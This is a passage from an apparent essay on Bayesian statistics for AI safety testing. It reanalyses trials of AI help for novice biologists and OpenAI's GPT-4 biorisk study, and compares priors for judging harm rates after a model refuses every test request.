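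In the example, an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines produces an unusually confident answer with no sources. The posterior for the data risk has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the rating is about 0.98. Because this is above 0.90, the example's rules require two approved sources to agree before the assistant can give a confident answer.

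Banerjee and Raju invented these numbers to illustrate the method, and say a real system would need calibration for its particular use. That may be difficult because testers cannot directly observe whether "data risk" is above zero, whereas they can count how often a model gives a harmful answer. Until someone has compared the ratings with actual harm, a rating of 0.98 is much less informative than a 0.98 probability that a harm rate is above 5 per cent.

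## What do the two summaries say about the same trials of AI help with biology?

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. People with AI were no more likely to complete the core work than people without it. Yet a later Bayesian analysis of the same trial gave an 85.5 per cent probability that AI improves a beginner's chances on a typical task. Much of this contrast arises because the first result depends on only nine people who finished the core work, while the Bayesian analysis also counted everyone who succeeded at any single task.

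### The main result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone with low-risk materials on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

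The primary endpoint, the main outcome the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI help completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five without it (6.6 per cent). The p-value of 0.759 came from a one-sided test of the hypothesis that AI gives no advantage, so the researchers had presumed safety.

The researchers had expected 18.8 per cent of people to finish without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, but far fewer did. At the completion rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against an uplift of that size.

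The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value. Hong and colleagues divided the success rate with AI by the rate without it and got 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A tester who started by presuming that the AI was dangerous could have used this evidence to reject a fivefold uplift, but not a twofold one.

AI help looked more useful on some of the individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent without it. The p-value was 0.059, just too high to count as significant. With a uniform prior for each group's success rate, the same data give a probability of about 0.96 that AI raised the rate. Readers would hardly guess that "not significant" and "96 per cent" describe the same result. The probability that AI raised the success rate by more than half is only about 0.07.

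Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture result was significant, with a p-value of 0.025. But the researchers tested four tasks as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the cut-off to 0.0125, and neither cell culture result would have been significant.

### A curve from the pooled tasks

Because so few people completed the core work, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after the trial. The model used partial pooling across tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval (the range that holds 95 per cent of the posterior) of 0.74 to 2.62. The confidence interval for the primary endpoint has the same upper end by coincidence.

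The paper gives the probability of any benefit but not of larger uplifts. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, gives rough estimates of those probabilities. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are 1.26 apart, and the middle 95 per cent of a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 0.32. Centred on 1.42, this distribution gives an 86 per cent probability of any benefit, close to the published 85.5 per cent.

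The table compares this curve with a simpler Bayesian calculation that uses only the primary endpoint's completion counts and a uniform prior for each group's completion rate. Both columns are rough calculations from Hong and colleagues' results, not figures they published.

| AI multiplies the success rate by | Typical task, from the pooled estimate | All three core tasks, from the nine completions |
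|---|---|---|
| More than 1 (any benefit) | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| More than 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| More than 2 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| More than 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| More than 5 | Far below 0.001 | About 0.002 |

According to the pooled curve, AI probably helps beginners a little, has about a one in seven chance of more than doubling their success rate, and almost certainly does not multiply it by five. Hong and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, describing the effect as a modest benefit. Someone told only that there was "no significant difference" might instead conclude that the models were useless to beginners. The curve is more useful to a developer because it separates a small benefit from a dangerous one.

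The curve is least reliable at its far end. Under the log-normal distribution, the chance of a fivefold uplift is about 1 in 20,000, but that figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which five tasks are too few to establish. Easy tasks also limit how high the ratio can go. More than half the control group succeeded at cell culture, so the uplift would have been only 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

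### Why the pooled estimate answers another question

Both columns of the table are Bayesian, but the probability of any benefit is 0.86 in one and 0.36 in the other. A developer who had just replaced the p-value for the primary endpoint with a probability of exceedance would have reported 0.36. The 0.86 figure depends on pooling the tasks.

There are good reasons to pool the results. As Active Site pointed out in its own summary, there were only nine completions, so one or two lucky people could have reversed the result. By contrast, 95 people succeeded at cell culture. Other evidence also suggests that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people reached the step with AI than without it. The steps are not independent, however, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. In a separate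 Bayesian analysis, the probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81 to 96 per cent, depending on the task.

But a person who wants to make a virus has to succeed at every step, and the uplift on a typical task doesn't show how likely that is. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, an uplift of 1.42 on each would multiply to almost threefold overall. If AI were no help on one of them, the overall uplift would fall to about twofold. In the trial, people with AI did slightly worse at molecular cloning, where the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues used the pooled model to estimate the uplift for the core sequence and got 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 77.8 per cent probability of any benefit. Even this estimate draws on results from the other tasks.

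The pooled model may also count part of AI's benefit twice. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and more people with AI got that far. Fourteen people with AI and nine without then succeeded at virus production, a ratio of 1.54. Among those who had completed cell culture, 26 per cent with AI and 21 per cent without succeeded at virus production, a ratio of only 1.23.

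The researchers also chose this analysis after they knew how few people had finished. They compared four models and kept the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. All four gave broadly similar pooled estimates, which is reassuring, but the researchers hadn't committed to any of them in advance. The paper describes the priors only as "weakly informative", although the analysis code is public. The pooled estimate is good enough to guide the next trial, but for a release decision, a developer should specify the model and the priors before seeing any results. Hong and colleagues did not fully do this even for their significance test. They replaced the test they had registered because so few people had succeeded, although they chose the new one before they knew which participants had used AI.

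### How much uplift would matter?

The probability that AI helps at all is of little use for a safety decision, because a good textbook also helps. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what larger effects would mean for the risk of an outbreak. The survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, consisted of responses from 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

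Before the results were known, the median forecast was that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, a 2.25-fold uplift. Virologists were the furthest off; their median forecasts were 30 per cent for the control group and 40 per cent for the AI group. The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

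Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine that a repeat of the trial in 2026 had found a fivefold uplift, with 25 per cent of the AI group completing the core tasks and 5 per cent of the control group. The median risk rose by 0.4 percentage points to 0.7 per cent, which amounts to one additional major outbreak in 250 such years. Many people would consider that far too great a risk to accept for releasing a model. If a regulator agreed and set the limit at fivefold, the 2025 models would have been well under it by either summary.

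The survey is only a rough guide to where a limit should be. In the first round, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more. Their answers also reflect what a fivefold result would indicate about the world, including how capable AI had become in general, so they are not estimates of how much harm the beginners' extra skill would cause by itself.

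The ratio may not be the best quantity to limit. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 1.3 per cent if half of the participants could complete the core tasks, and 0.3 per cent if only 5 per cent could. A model that raised the success rate from 1 to 5 per cent would have the same fivefold uplift as one that raised it from 5 to 25 per cent, but far fewer people would be able to do the work.

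In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, expressed uplift as a difference instead of a ratio, and gave a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 2025 trial ran from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9, so it excluded a gain of 15. A standard frequentist summary was enough to show this, and a probability of exceedance would have added little. That probability would matter more if the limit were a twofold uplift, which the confidence interval does not exclude. The table gives a twofold uplift a probability of 0.07 or 0.14, and whether that is low enough depends on the developer's action cut-off.

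The threshold also depends on which ability testers measure. In the earlier study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94 per cent of individual experts on such questions. Participants in the 2025 trial could use o3, as well as Claude Opus 4, which had multiplied scores for written plans by 2.53 in Anthropic's acquisition trial. A threshold based on written answers would therefore have made the models look much more dangerous than one based on laboratory work.

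After learning the results of the 2025 trial, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. That seems sensible, because the trial made a large uplift less likely but covered only one group of people and one generation of models. Righetti warns that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice. For instance, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Neither column of the table accounts for this, because both show only how much the results might vary among people who used the models in the same way.

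### The argument over OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The dispute about OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4 was partly about statistics and partly about the lack of an agreed limit. In the study, 50 experts and 50 students had up to five hours for written tasks, and half of them had GPT-4. The experts with AI access used a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Specialists scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

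Besides accuracy, OpenAI measured completeness, innovation, the time people took and how difficult they found the tasks. GPT-4 raised average completeness by 0.82 points out of ten for experts and 0.41 for students, but did not save time or make the answers more innovative. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons. If OpenAI applied its Bonferroni correction to all 50, a result needed a p-value of 0.001 or less to be significant. With about 25 people on each side of every comparison, only a very large effect was likely to reach that threshold.

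OpenAI's footnote implies that the difference in total accuracy was significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05 without the correction. If so, a weak prior would give a probability of roughly 95 per cent or more that GPT-4 improved total accuracy. OpenAI could have published that figure beside its statement that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Readers would then have known that some benefit was very likely, and could have debated whether a gain of 0.88 points was dangerous.

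Marcus, who objected to the correction, also pointed out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. Marcus argued that if the model made no difference, this would be like getting tails on five coin tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if the group with GPT-4 happened to include more able people, they would probably have done better on every task. The five results therefore carry less information than five separate coin tosses.

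Marcus's most striking figure was a fourfold increase in the chance of success on one task. It came from OpenAI's count of people who scored at least 8 out of 10, the level OpenAI had chosen as a sign of concern. Four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of the 25 without it. With uniform priors, these counts give a probability of about 0.90 that GPT-4 helped and about 0.65 that it more than doubled the success rate.

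Those probabilities are less alarming than they sound, because Marcus picked out one of the most striking results after seeing them all. Bayesian calculations do not remove this selection problem if the analyst looks at each task separately and reports only the highest probability. A hierarchical model of all the tasks would probably have moved the estimate for this one towards the others. It could have been fairer than either the strict correction or the single striking result, although with so few people its conclusions would have depended heavily on the prior.

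The scores would have been hard to interpret with any statistical summary. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. Walsh noted that someone who knew most of the answer could therefore score about the same as someone who knew none of it. A one-point gain might reflect one corrected mistake or a much better understanding of the whole task. OpenAI also acknowledged that it did not know how much additional access to information would be dangerous. A probability curve would have shown how likely each size of improvement was, but OpenAI would still have had no agreed limit to compare those improvements with.

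## Which prior should be used when few or no harms have been seen?

No single prior suits every test, and when a model has given no harmful answers, the choice of prior can determine the result. Suppose testers send a model 300 independent restricted requests and it refuses them all. Under three standard priors, the probability that its harm rate exceeds a limit of 1 in 1,000 is 0.74, 0.44 and 0.002. A developer should therefore commit to a few beliefs about the harm rate that it can defend, calculate with the least favourable prior that fits them, and also publish the results under other priors. This approach fails if the limit is so low that 300 trials give almost no information about whether the harm rate exceeds it.

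### Three priors and 300 refusals

With a uniform prior, 300 refusals give a Beta(1, 301) posterior for the harm rate, and the share of it above a limit *L* is

(1 − *L*)^301

For a limit of 1 per cent this is 0.99^301, or about 0.049. For a limit of 0.1 per cent it is 0.999^301, or about 0.74.

The Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½), which gives extra weight to rates close to 0 and 1. Its main attraction is that the conclusions don't depend on whether the analyst expresses the rate as a percentage, as odds or on some other scale. After 300 trials with no harms, the posterior is Beta(0.5, 300.5), which gives a probability of 0.014 that the rate is above 1 per cent and 0.44 that it is above 0.1 per cent.

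A zero-weighted prior puts half its weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly from 0 to 1. A run of 300 refusals is certain if the rate is zero, but has an average probability of only 1/301 if the rate comes from the uniform half. The refusals therefore move the odds from even to 301 to 1 in favour of zero, leaving a probability of 1/302 that the rate is above zero. If it is above zero, the probability that it exceeds the limit of 0.1 per cent is 0.74, so the overall probability of exceeding the limit is 0.74 × 1/302, or about 0.002.

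| Prior | Over 1%, before test | Over 1%, after test | Over 0.1%, before test | Over 0.1%, after test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.99 | 0.049 | 0.999 | 0.74 |
| Jeffreys | 0.94 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Half on zero, half uniform | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

The uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary harmful answer to the real count, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. That difference would hardly matter in a test with 30 real harmful answers, but it matters when there are none, because the only harmful answers in the calculation are then the imaginary ones.

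### The uniform prior is not neutral

The uniform prior has one practical advantage, which is that a regulator used to confidence bounds would find its results familiar. Statisticians often use the "rule of three", by which the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate after no events in *n* trials is about 3/*n*, or 1 per cent for 300 trials. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common priors meant to carry no information, only the uniform prior and one other agree with this rule.

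A uniform prior favours the conclusion that a model is dangerous when the harm limit is 5 per cent, and favours it more strongly when the limit is lower. Before any test, it implies a 99.9 per cent chance that the model's harm rate is above 0.1 per cent. It also implies a 90 per cent chance that the model answers more than one restricted request in ten, which hardly anyone would believe of a model with modern safety training.

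The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guideline for drug companies, says that there are several ways to express a lack of information in a prior and that none is universally preferred. It warns that when the data are thin, such a prior may put weight on values known to be unlikely, which can have a large effect on the estimates. The choice of scale also matters, because a prior that is flat across harm rates is very uneven across orders of magnitude. It gives the range from 10 to 100 per cent a hundred times the weight of the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent.

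Analysts can also go wrong by matching the prior's average to the rate they expect. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines a Beta(0.01, 9.99) prior, whose average is 1 in 1,000. In its example, intervals based on this prior contained the true rate only about 10 per cent of the time, even when that rate was exactly 1 in 1,000. The prior puts most of its probability very close to zero, and a small probability of much higher rates pulls up the average. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, a developer could describe this prior as "centred on the limit", although it implies only a 4 per cent chance that the model is over that limit. After 300 refusals, the chance would be below 1 per cent.

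### Can a harm rate be exactly zero?

The zero-weighted prior comes from an old problem with the uniform prior. Suppose a model will receive a million requests in all and has refused the first 300. With a uniform prior on the total number of refusals, the probability that it will refuse every request is 301 in 1,000,001. As the planned total grows, this probability falls towards zero, however many refusals the testers have already seen. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes how Jeffreys responded to this kind of criticism by giving part of the prior's weight to the two extreme results, all successes and no successes.

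Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, compare several such priors. Prompted by reports that software had caused two Boeing 737 Max crashes, they asked when an unbroken run of successful tests is enough to certify a product. If the prior puts a quarter of its weight on permanent success and a quarter on permanent failure, the probability of permanent success after *n* successes is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 3). A later prior by the statistician José Bernardo puts half its weight on permanent success and none on permanent failure, which raises the probability to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 300 successes, this is 301/302, as in the AI example. Singpurwalla and Lai conclude that whether tests can certify a product depends on the assessor's prior.

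Putting prior weight on a harm rate of exactly zero makes sense for some engineered systems. A simple shutdown circuit may contain no faults, and engineers can sometimes verify this. The case is weaker for a language model's refusals, because the model normally chooses each word at random from a distribution that gives every possible word some probability. Its chance of a harmful answer may be tiny but is rarely zero. A rate of exactly zero is more plausible when the harm requires a task completely beyond the model's ability.

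The zero-weighted prior is also very sensitive to a single harmful answer. If one of the 300 answers were harmful, a rate of zero would be impossible and only the uniform half of the prior would remain. The probability that the rate exceeds 0.1 per cent would jump from 0.002 to 0.96. An analyst who would not change their mind that much after one harmful answer should not use this prior.

### Priors that presume danger

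A sceptical prior builds in an unfavourable assumption that the data must overcome. The FDA suggests considering one for a drug trial when several closely related drugs have failed, because another apparent success then deserves caution. For a dangerous capability, the equivalent prior puts most of its weight above the limit.

The result depends heavily on where above the limit the prior's weight lies. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, and an analyst spreads 90 per cent of the prior evenly between 1 and 2 per cent and the other 10 per cent evenly below 1 per cent. After 300 refusals in a row, the probability that the model is over the limit is still about 0.30. Under the uniform prior, that probability started even higher, at 0.99, but fell to 0.049, because most of the prior's weight was on rates far above 2 per cent, and a model with such a rate would almost never refuse 300 requests in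 a row.

A developer could therefore describe the uniform prior as "presuming danger" even though it mainly presumes the kind of danger that a short test easily rules out. A useful sceptical prior concentrates on rates slightly above the limit, which are harder to distinguish from acceptable ones. However, safe models will then need more testing. In this example, the developer would need about 510 refusals in a row to lower the probability to 0.05.

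### Borrowing from earlier models

An informative prior uses evidence from outside the test, such as results from the previous model in the same family or from related tasks. The simplest method is to count the old trials as if they were new ones. If the previous model refused all of 2,000 similar requests, adding those refusals to the 300 new ones lowers the probability that the new model's rate is above 0.1 per cent from 0.74 to 0.10.

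That treats the two models as identical. A power prior reduces the weight of the old data by a fixed factor. If each old trial counts as a tenth of a new one, the 2,000 refusals count as 200 and the probability is 0.61. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) explains that analysts often read the total number of imaginary trials in a beta prior as its effective sample size. This number shows readers whether the borrowed evidence outweighs the new test.

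The FDA warns that if researchers counted adult trial results at full weight when testing a medicine for children, the adult data alone would often meet the standard for success, whatever happened in the children's trial. The same problem applies to AI. With a limit of 1 per cent, 2,000 refusals by an old model, counted at full weight, would clear the new model before anyone had tested it.

Old results can also conflict with new ones. Suppose the new model gives 6 harmful answers to 300 requests. With a uniform prior and only the new data, the probability that its rate is above 1 per cent is 0.97. If the prior also includes the old model's 2,000 refusals at full weight, that probability falls below 1 in 10,000. An analyst who looked only at the second figure would miss strong evidence that the new model is worse.

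A mixture prior guards against relying on an old record that doesn't apply to the new model. The analyst might give an 80 per cent chance that the record applies and use a uniform prior for the other 20 per cent. Six harmful answers would be very surprising if the old record applied, so nearly all the weight shifts to the uniform prior, and the probability that the new model's rate of harmful answers is over 1 per cent is 0.96.

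The mixture gives much less protection when the new model refuses everything. For the limit of 0.1 per cent, the probability after 300 refusals is 0.10, the same as when the analyst borrowed the old record in full. The uniform part of the prior put most of its weight on high harm rates, so a test with no harms sharply reduces that part's influence. If the analyst instead spreads the 20 per cent evenly over rates from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the probability is 0.16. The alternative in a mixture should realistically describe how the new model might be worse, which a uniform distribution over all possible rates rarely does.

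How much to discount an old model's clean record also depends on why it was clean. If the old model refused because of its safety training, and the developer trained the new one in the same way, the record is relevant. If the old model failed at a hacking task because it lacked the skill, its record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. The FDA cites Rebyota, an approved treatment for recurrent gut infections. The analysis of its final trial borrowed data from an earlier trial of the same product. AI developers would usually be borrowing data from a different product, which they built the new model to surpass.

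### Asking experts

If there is no comparable model, the developer can ask experts. An expert might give a rate that the true rate is equally likely to be above or below, and a higher rate that it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. If these are 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, the analyst can fit a bell curve to the logarithm of the rate, which spreads the probability over several orders of magnitude. After 300 refusals, the probability that the true rate exceeds 0.1 per cent falls from 0.50 to about 0.32, and the probability that it exceeds 1 per cent falls from 0.05 to about 0.001.

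This prior is easier to defend than a uniform one, because someone believed it before the test. But experts can be wrong about new technology. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed greatly overestimated how many novices with AI help would complete the core laboratory tasks. They overestimated the danger, but the next group may underestimate it, and experts employed by the developer may have reasons to be optimistic. The FDA says that companies should settle how they will interview experts, and consult the agency, before they begin.

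### The FDA's rules for a prior

The draft guidance as a whole is a good model for AI developers. It is not binding and mainly concerns whether drugs work, but it deals with the same temptation to choose convenient assumptions. Under the guidance, a company should specify and justify the full prior in the trial's protocol. It should decide which kinds of evidence will count before searching for them, include contrary evidence, and explain why it left out any source. These steps make it harder to build a prior from only the most favourable studies.

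The company should then measure the prior's influence, for instance by reporting its effective sample size and the result it would produce with no new data. It should also plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors, and publish their results with the main one. In the AI example, a developer who reported 0.002 would also have to publish 0.44 and 0.74.

The rules on conflict between the prior and the data are just as useful. Before the trial, the company should simulate what would happen if the prior were wrong by various amounts. Afterwards, it should check whether the results were surprising under the prior and report what it finds. For an AI test, the simulations should include a new model that is several times more dangerous than the old one, so that the developer can see how often its prior would let such a model pass.

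None of this determines which prior is right. The FDA expects to agree on the prior with the company before the trial, and advises companies to allow time for that discussion. Drug trials take years, so a few weeks of discussion add relatively little delay. AI developers often have much less time between finishing a model and releasing it, so they would probably need to agree on the method before the model exists.

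### Stating a few beliefs and taking the worst prior

Few people can justify a whole distribution for a harm rate, but they may be able to defend one or two statements about it, such as "there is a 50 per cent chance that the rate is no more than 1 in 1,000". Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and other software-safety researchers developed conservative Bayesian inference for assessors with this problem, who were working on systems such as the automatic shutdown equipment in nuclear power stations. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. A mathematician then looks at all the priors that fit those beliefs and finds the one that gives the least reassuring result.

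Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove what this prior looks like in a simple case. Suppose the assessor believes with probability *w* that the harm rate is at or below some goal *g*, which is stricter than the limit *L*. If *n* trials produce no harm, the probability of exceedance is at most

(1 − *w*)(1 − *L*)^*n* ÷ [*w*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *L*)^*n*]

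The worst prior puts weight on only two rates. All the favourable weight is exactly at the goal, because a model there is slightly less likely to pass every trial than a safer one. The rest is just above the limit, where a dangerous model is most likely to pass.

Suppose there are 300 refusals, the limit is 1 per cent, the goal is 0.1 per cent, and the assessor is 50 per cent confident that the model meets the goal. Under any prior consistent with that belief, the probability that the model exceeds the limit is at most (0.5 × 0.049) / (0.5 × 0.741 + 0.5 × 0.049), or about 0.06. This upper bound would be about 0.007 if the assessor were 90 per cent confident, and about 0.37 if the assessor were 10 per cent confident.

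Zhao and colleagues' main example was self-driving cars. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, a standard frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident. An assessor who was already 90 per cent sure that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million, while one who was only 10 per cent sure would need 476 million. The method can therefore require less evidence than a significance test, but only if the assessor starts with a strong belief that the car is safe, and that belief has to be justified.

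An assessor who specifies a full prior can need far fewer trials than one who states only a few beliefs about the failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, asked how many flawless trials an assessor needs to be 99 per cent confident that the next 46 will also be flawless. With a uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. When they kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, and assumed the worst-case distribution within each range, the answer rose to 46,861. Assumptions about the prior's exact shape, which few assessors could defend, had therefore replaced about nine-tenths of the testing.

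Conservative inference can also show how much an earlier version's record tells us about a new version. Zhao and colleagues imagine that a company updates a car after it has driven 69 million miles without a fatal accident. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs about 19 million miles, and if 80 per cent sure, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original's 69 million because the assessor had a strong belief about the original's safety but thinks the new version is only probably no worse. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident in the original but at most 10 per cent confident that the update is no worse, there is no guarantee, however long the original's record. The developer of a much more capable AI model may well have that little confidence that it is no worse than its predecessor.

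The worst prior in this method depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it for a different question can produce results that are too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad found that, with some sets of beliefs, no amount of later success would restore the required confidence after a single failure, because the assessor had never ruled out very high failure rates. The formula above also assumes independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the approach to dependent trials, and Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can have a significant effect.

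*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" instead of conservative, which means using all the available information and reporting the full posterior. A deliberately cautious figure can mislead when someone uses it in a further calculation. If a developer inflates the probability of danger and then chooses a strict cut-off because the harm would be severe, it has added caution twice without knowing how much. This is a good reason to publish a best estimate alongside the worst case, but a weaker reason to use the best estimate alone when the person who produces it wants the model released.

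### A cautious hypothesis instead of a cautious prior

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) also look for a worst case, but among hypotheses about how the world works rather than among priors, as in conservative inference. They keep one prior over these hypotheses and base the decision on a hypothesis that predicts a lot of harm but is still plausible given the data. They intend this as a check on each action while an AI system is running, not as a test before release.

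They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging the members' predictions could drown out the correct one. The highest prediction is always at least as high as the correct one, but it may come from an absurd theory. So the rule ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. The bound on harm is the highest prediction among the remaining theories. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.

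To apply the rule to the 300 refusals, suppose three hypotheses are equally likely before the test, with harm rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 20. After the test, their probabilities are about 0.81, 0.19 and almost zero. For a 95 per cent guarantee, α has to be below 0.05 × ⅓, or about 0.017. The rule keeps the first two hypotheses and drops the third, so the bound is 1 in 200. The average harm rate under the posterior is lower, at about 1 in 1,000.

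This bound also depends on the prior. If the prior gave the true hypothesis a probability of one in a million, α would have to be below 1 in 20 million, and the rule would keep many far-fetched hypotheses. If the prior left out the true hypothesis, the bound would not be guaranteed to hold. In the example, for instance, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 fits none of the three descriptions. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* therefore describes the result as assuming "a sufficiently broad prior".

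Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which too large a reward caused an explosion and ended play. The check blocked almost every action when α was close to zero and allowed frequent explosions when α was close to one. At values in between, it performed much like a simple average over the posterior, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an unsolved problem. Conservative inference is easier to apply to a release decision because an assessor has to defend only a few statements about one harm rate.

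### When the developer chooses the prior

The most serious objection to any of these methods is that the developer has an interest in the answer. Suppose a company had to show a probability below 0.05 that its model's harm rate exceeds 0.1 per cent. After 300 refusals, it would fail with a uniform or Jeffreys prior but pass with a zero-weighted one. It could therefore pass by changing the prior, without running another test, which it could not do with a significance test that presumes danger.

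Ji replies that frequentist methods also rely on prior assumptions. Researchers planning a trial have to guess how large an effect is and how common the outcome will be, and a Bayesian prior makes such guesses explicit, so others can dispute them. This is true, but wrong guesses have different consequences in the two methods. If a developer plans a significance test that presumes the model is dangerous, a wrong guess may make the test too small, and a safe model may fail. The limit on how often a dangerous model passes still holds. In a Bayesian analysis, a wrong prior can cause a dangerous model to pass.

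Fixing the prior in advance prevents the developer from choosing it after seeing the test result. But developers test their models informally throughout training, so a company that has already seen a thousand refusals in private can register a prior that it knows will favor it. The rule would also have to cover those earlier results, for example by requiring the developer to disclose them.

An outside body, such as a regulator or a national AI safety institute, could set the prior instead. It would have no product to release and could apply the same prior to every company. But its rule would need to be precise. Suppose it required only that the prior probability of the model's rate being over 0.1 per cent be at least 50 per cent, to the nearest per cent. The zero-weighted prior meets that requirement and gives a probability of 0.002 after 300 refusals. A Beta(1, 693) prior also meets it but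 gives 0.37, because much more of its weight is on rates near the limit. The body would have to specify the shape of the prior, or specify a few beliefs and require the worst prior that fits them. If it specified a 50 per cent belief that the rate is no more than 1 in 10,000, the worst case would be 0.43.

The outside body would also know less than the developer about how the model was trained. A fixed prior would leave out good evidence that a particular model is safe, so some developers would have to run more tests than they needed. That seems acceptable for a release decision with severe consequences, particularly if a developer can ask for a different prior and publish its reasons.

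Publishing the results under several priors takes less work and needs no new institution. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents software that does this for language models. The user supplies a set of priors, and the program reports an envelope of posteriors instead of a single curve. It also weights each kind of task by how often people are expected to use the model for it. It assumes that every task starts in a fresh session, so it doesn't suit agents that carry information from one task to the next.

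If every prior in the envelope gives a probability on the same side of the action cut-off, the choice among them doesn't affect the decision. For the limit of 1 per cent, the three standard priors all give a probability below 0.05 after 300 refusals. The sceptical prior with most of its weight between 1 and 2 per cent gives 0.30, so the conclusion still depends on which priors the envelope includes. A developer could leave out priors that give unwelcome results. Somebody else should therefore choose the set, or the developer should publish its counts so that anyone can add a prior and repeat the calculation.

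These replies are not enough when the limit is far below any rate the test can detect. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the three standard priors give probabilities of 0.997, 0.94 and 0.003 that the model exceeds it after 300 refusals. A model at that limit would refuse all 300 requests 99.7 per cent of the time, so the test can barely distinguish it from a perfectly safe one. The low figure comes from the zero-weighted prior's assumption that any rate above zero is probably large. Even an honest, independent regulator would have little basis for choosing among the three priors if the ability was new and no earlier model was comparable. The developer could then report that the harm rate is probably below about 1 per cent, but it would need other evidence to show that the model meets the limit.

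## How many trials are needed, and what can more trials not settle?

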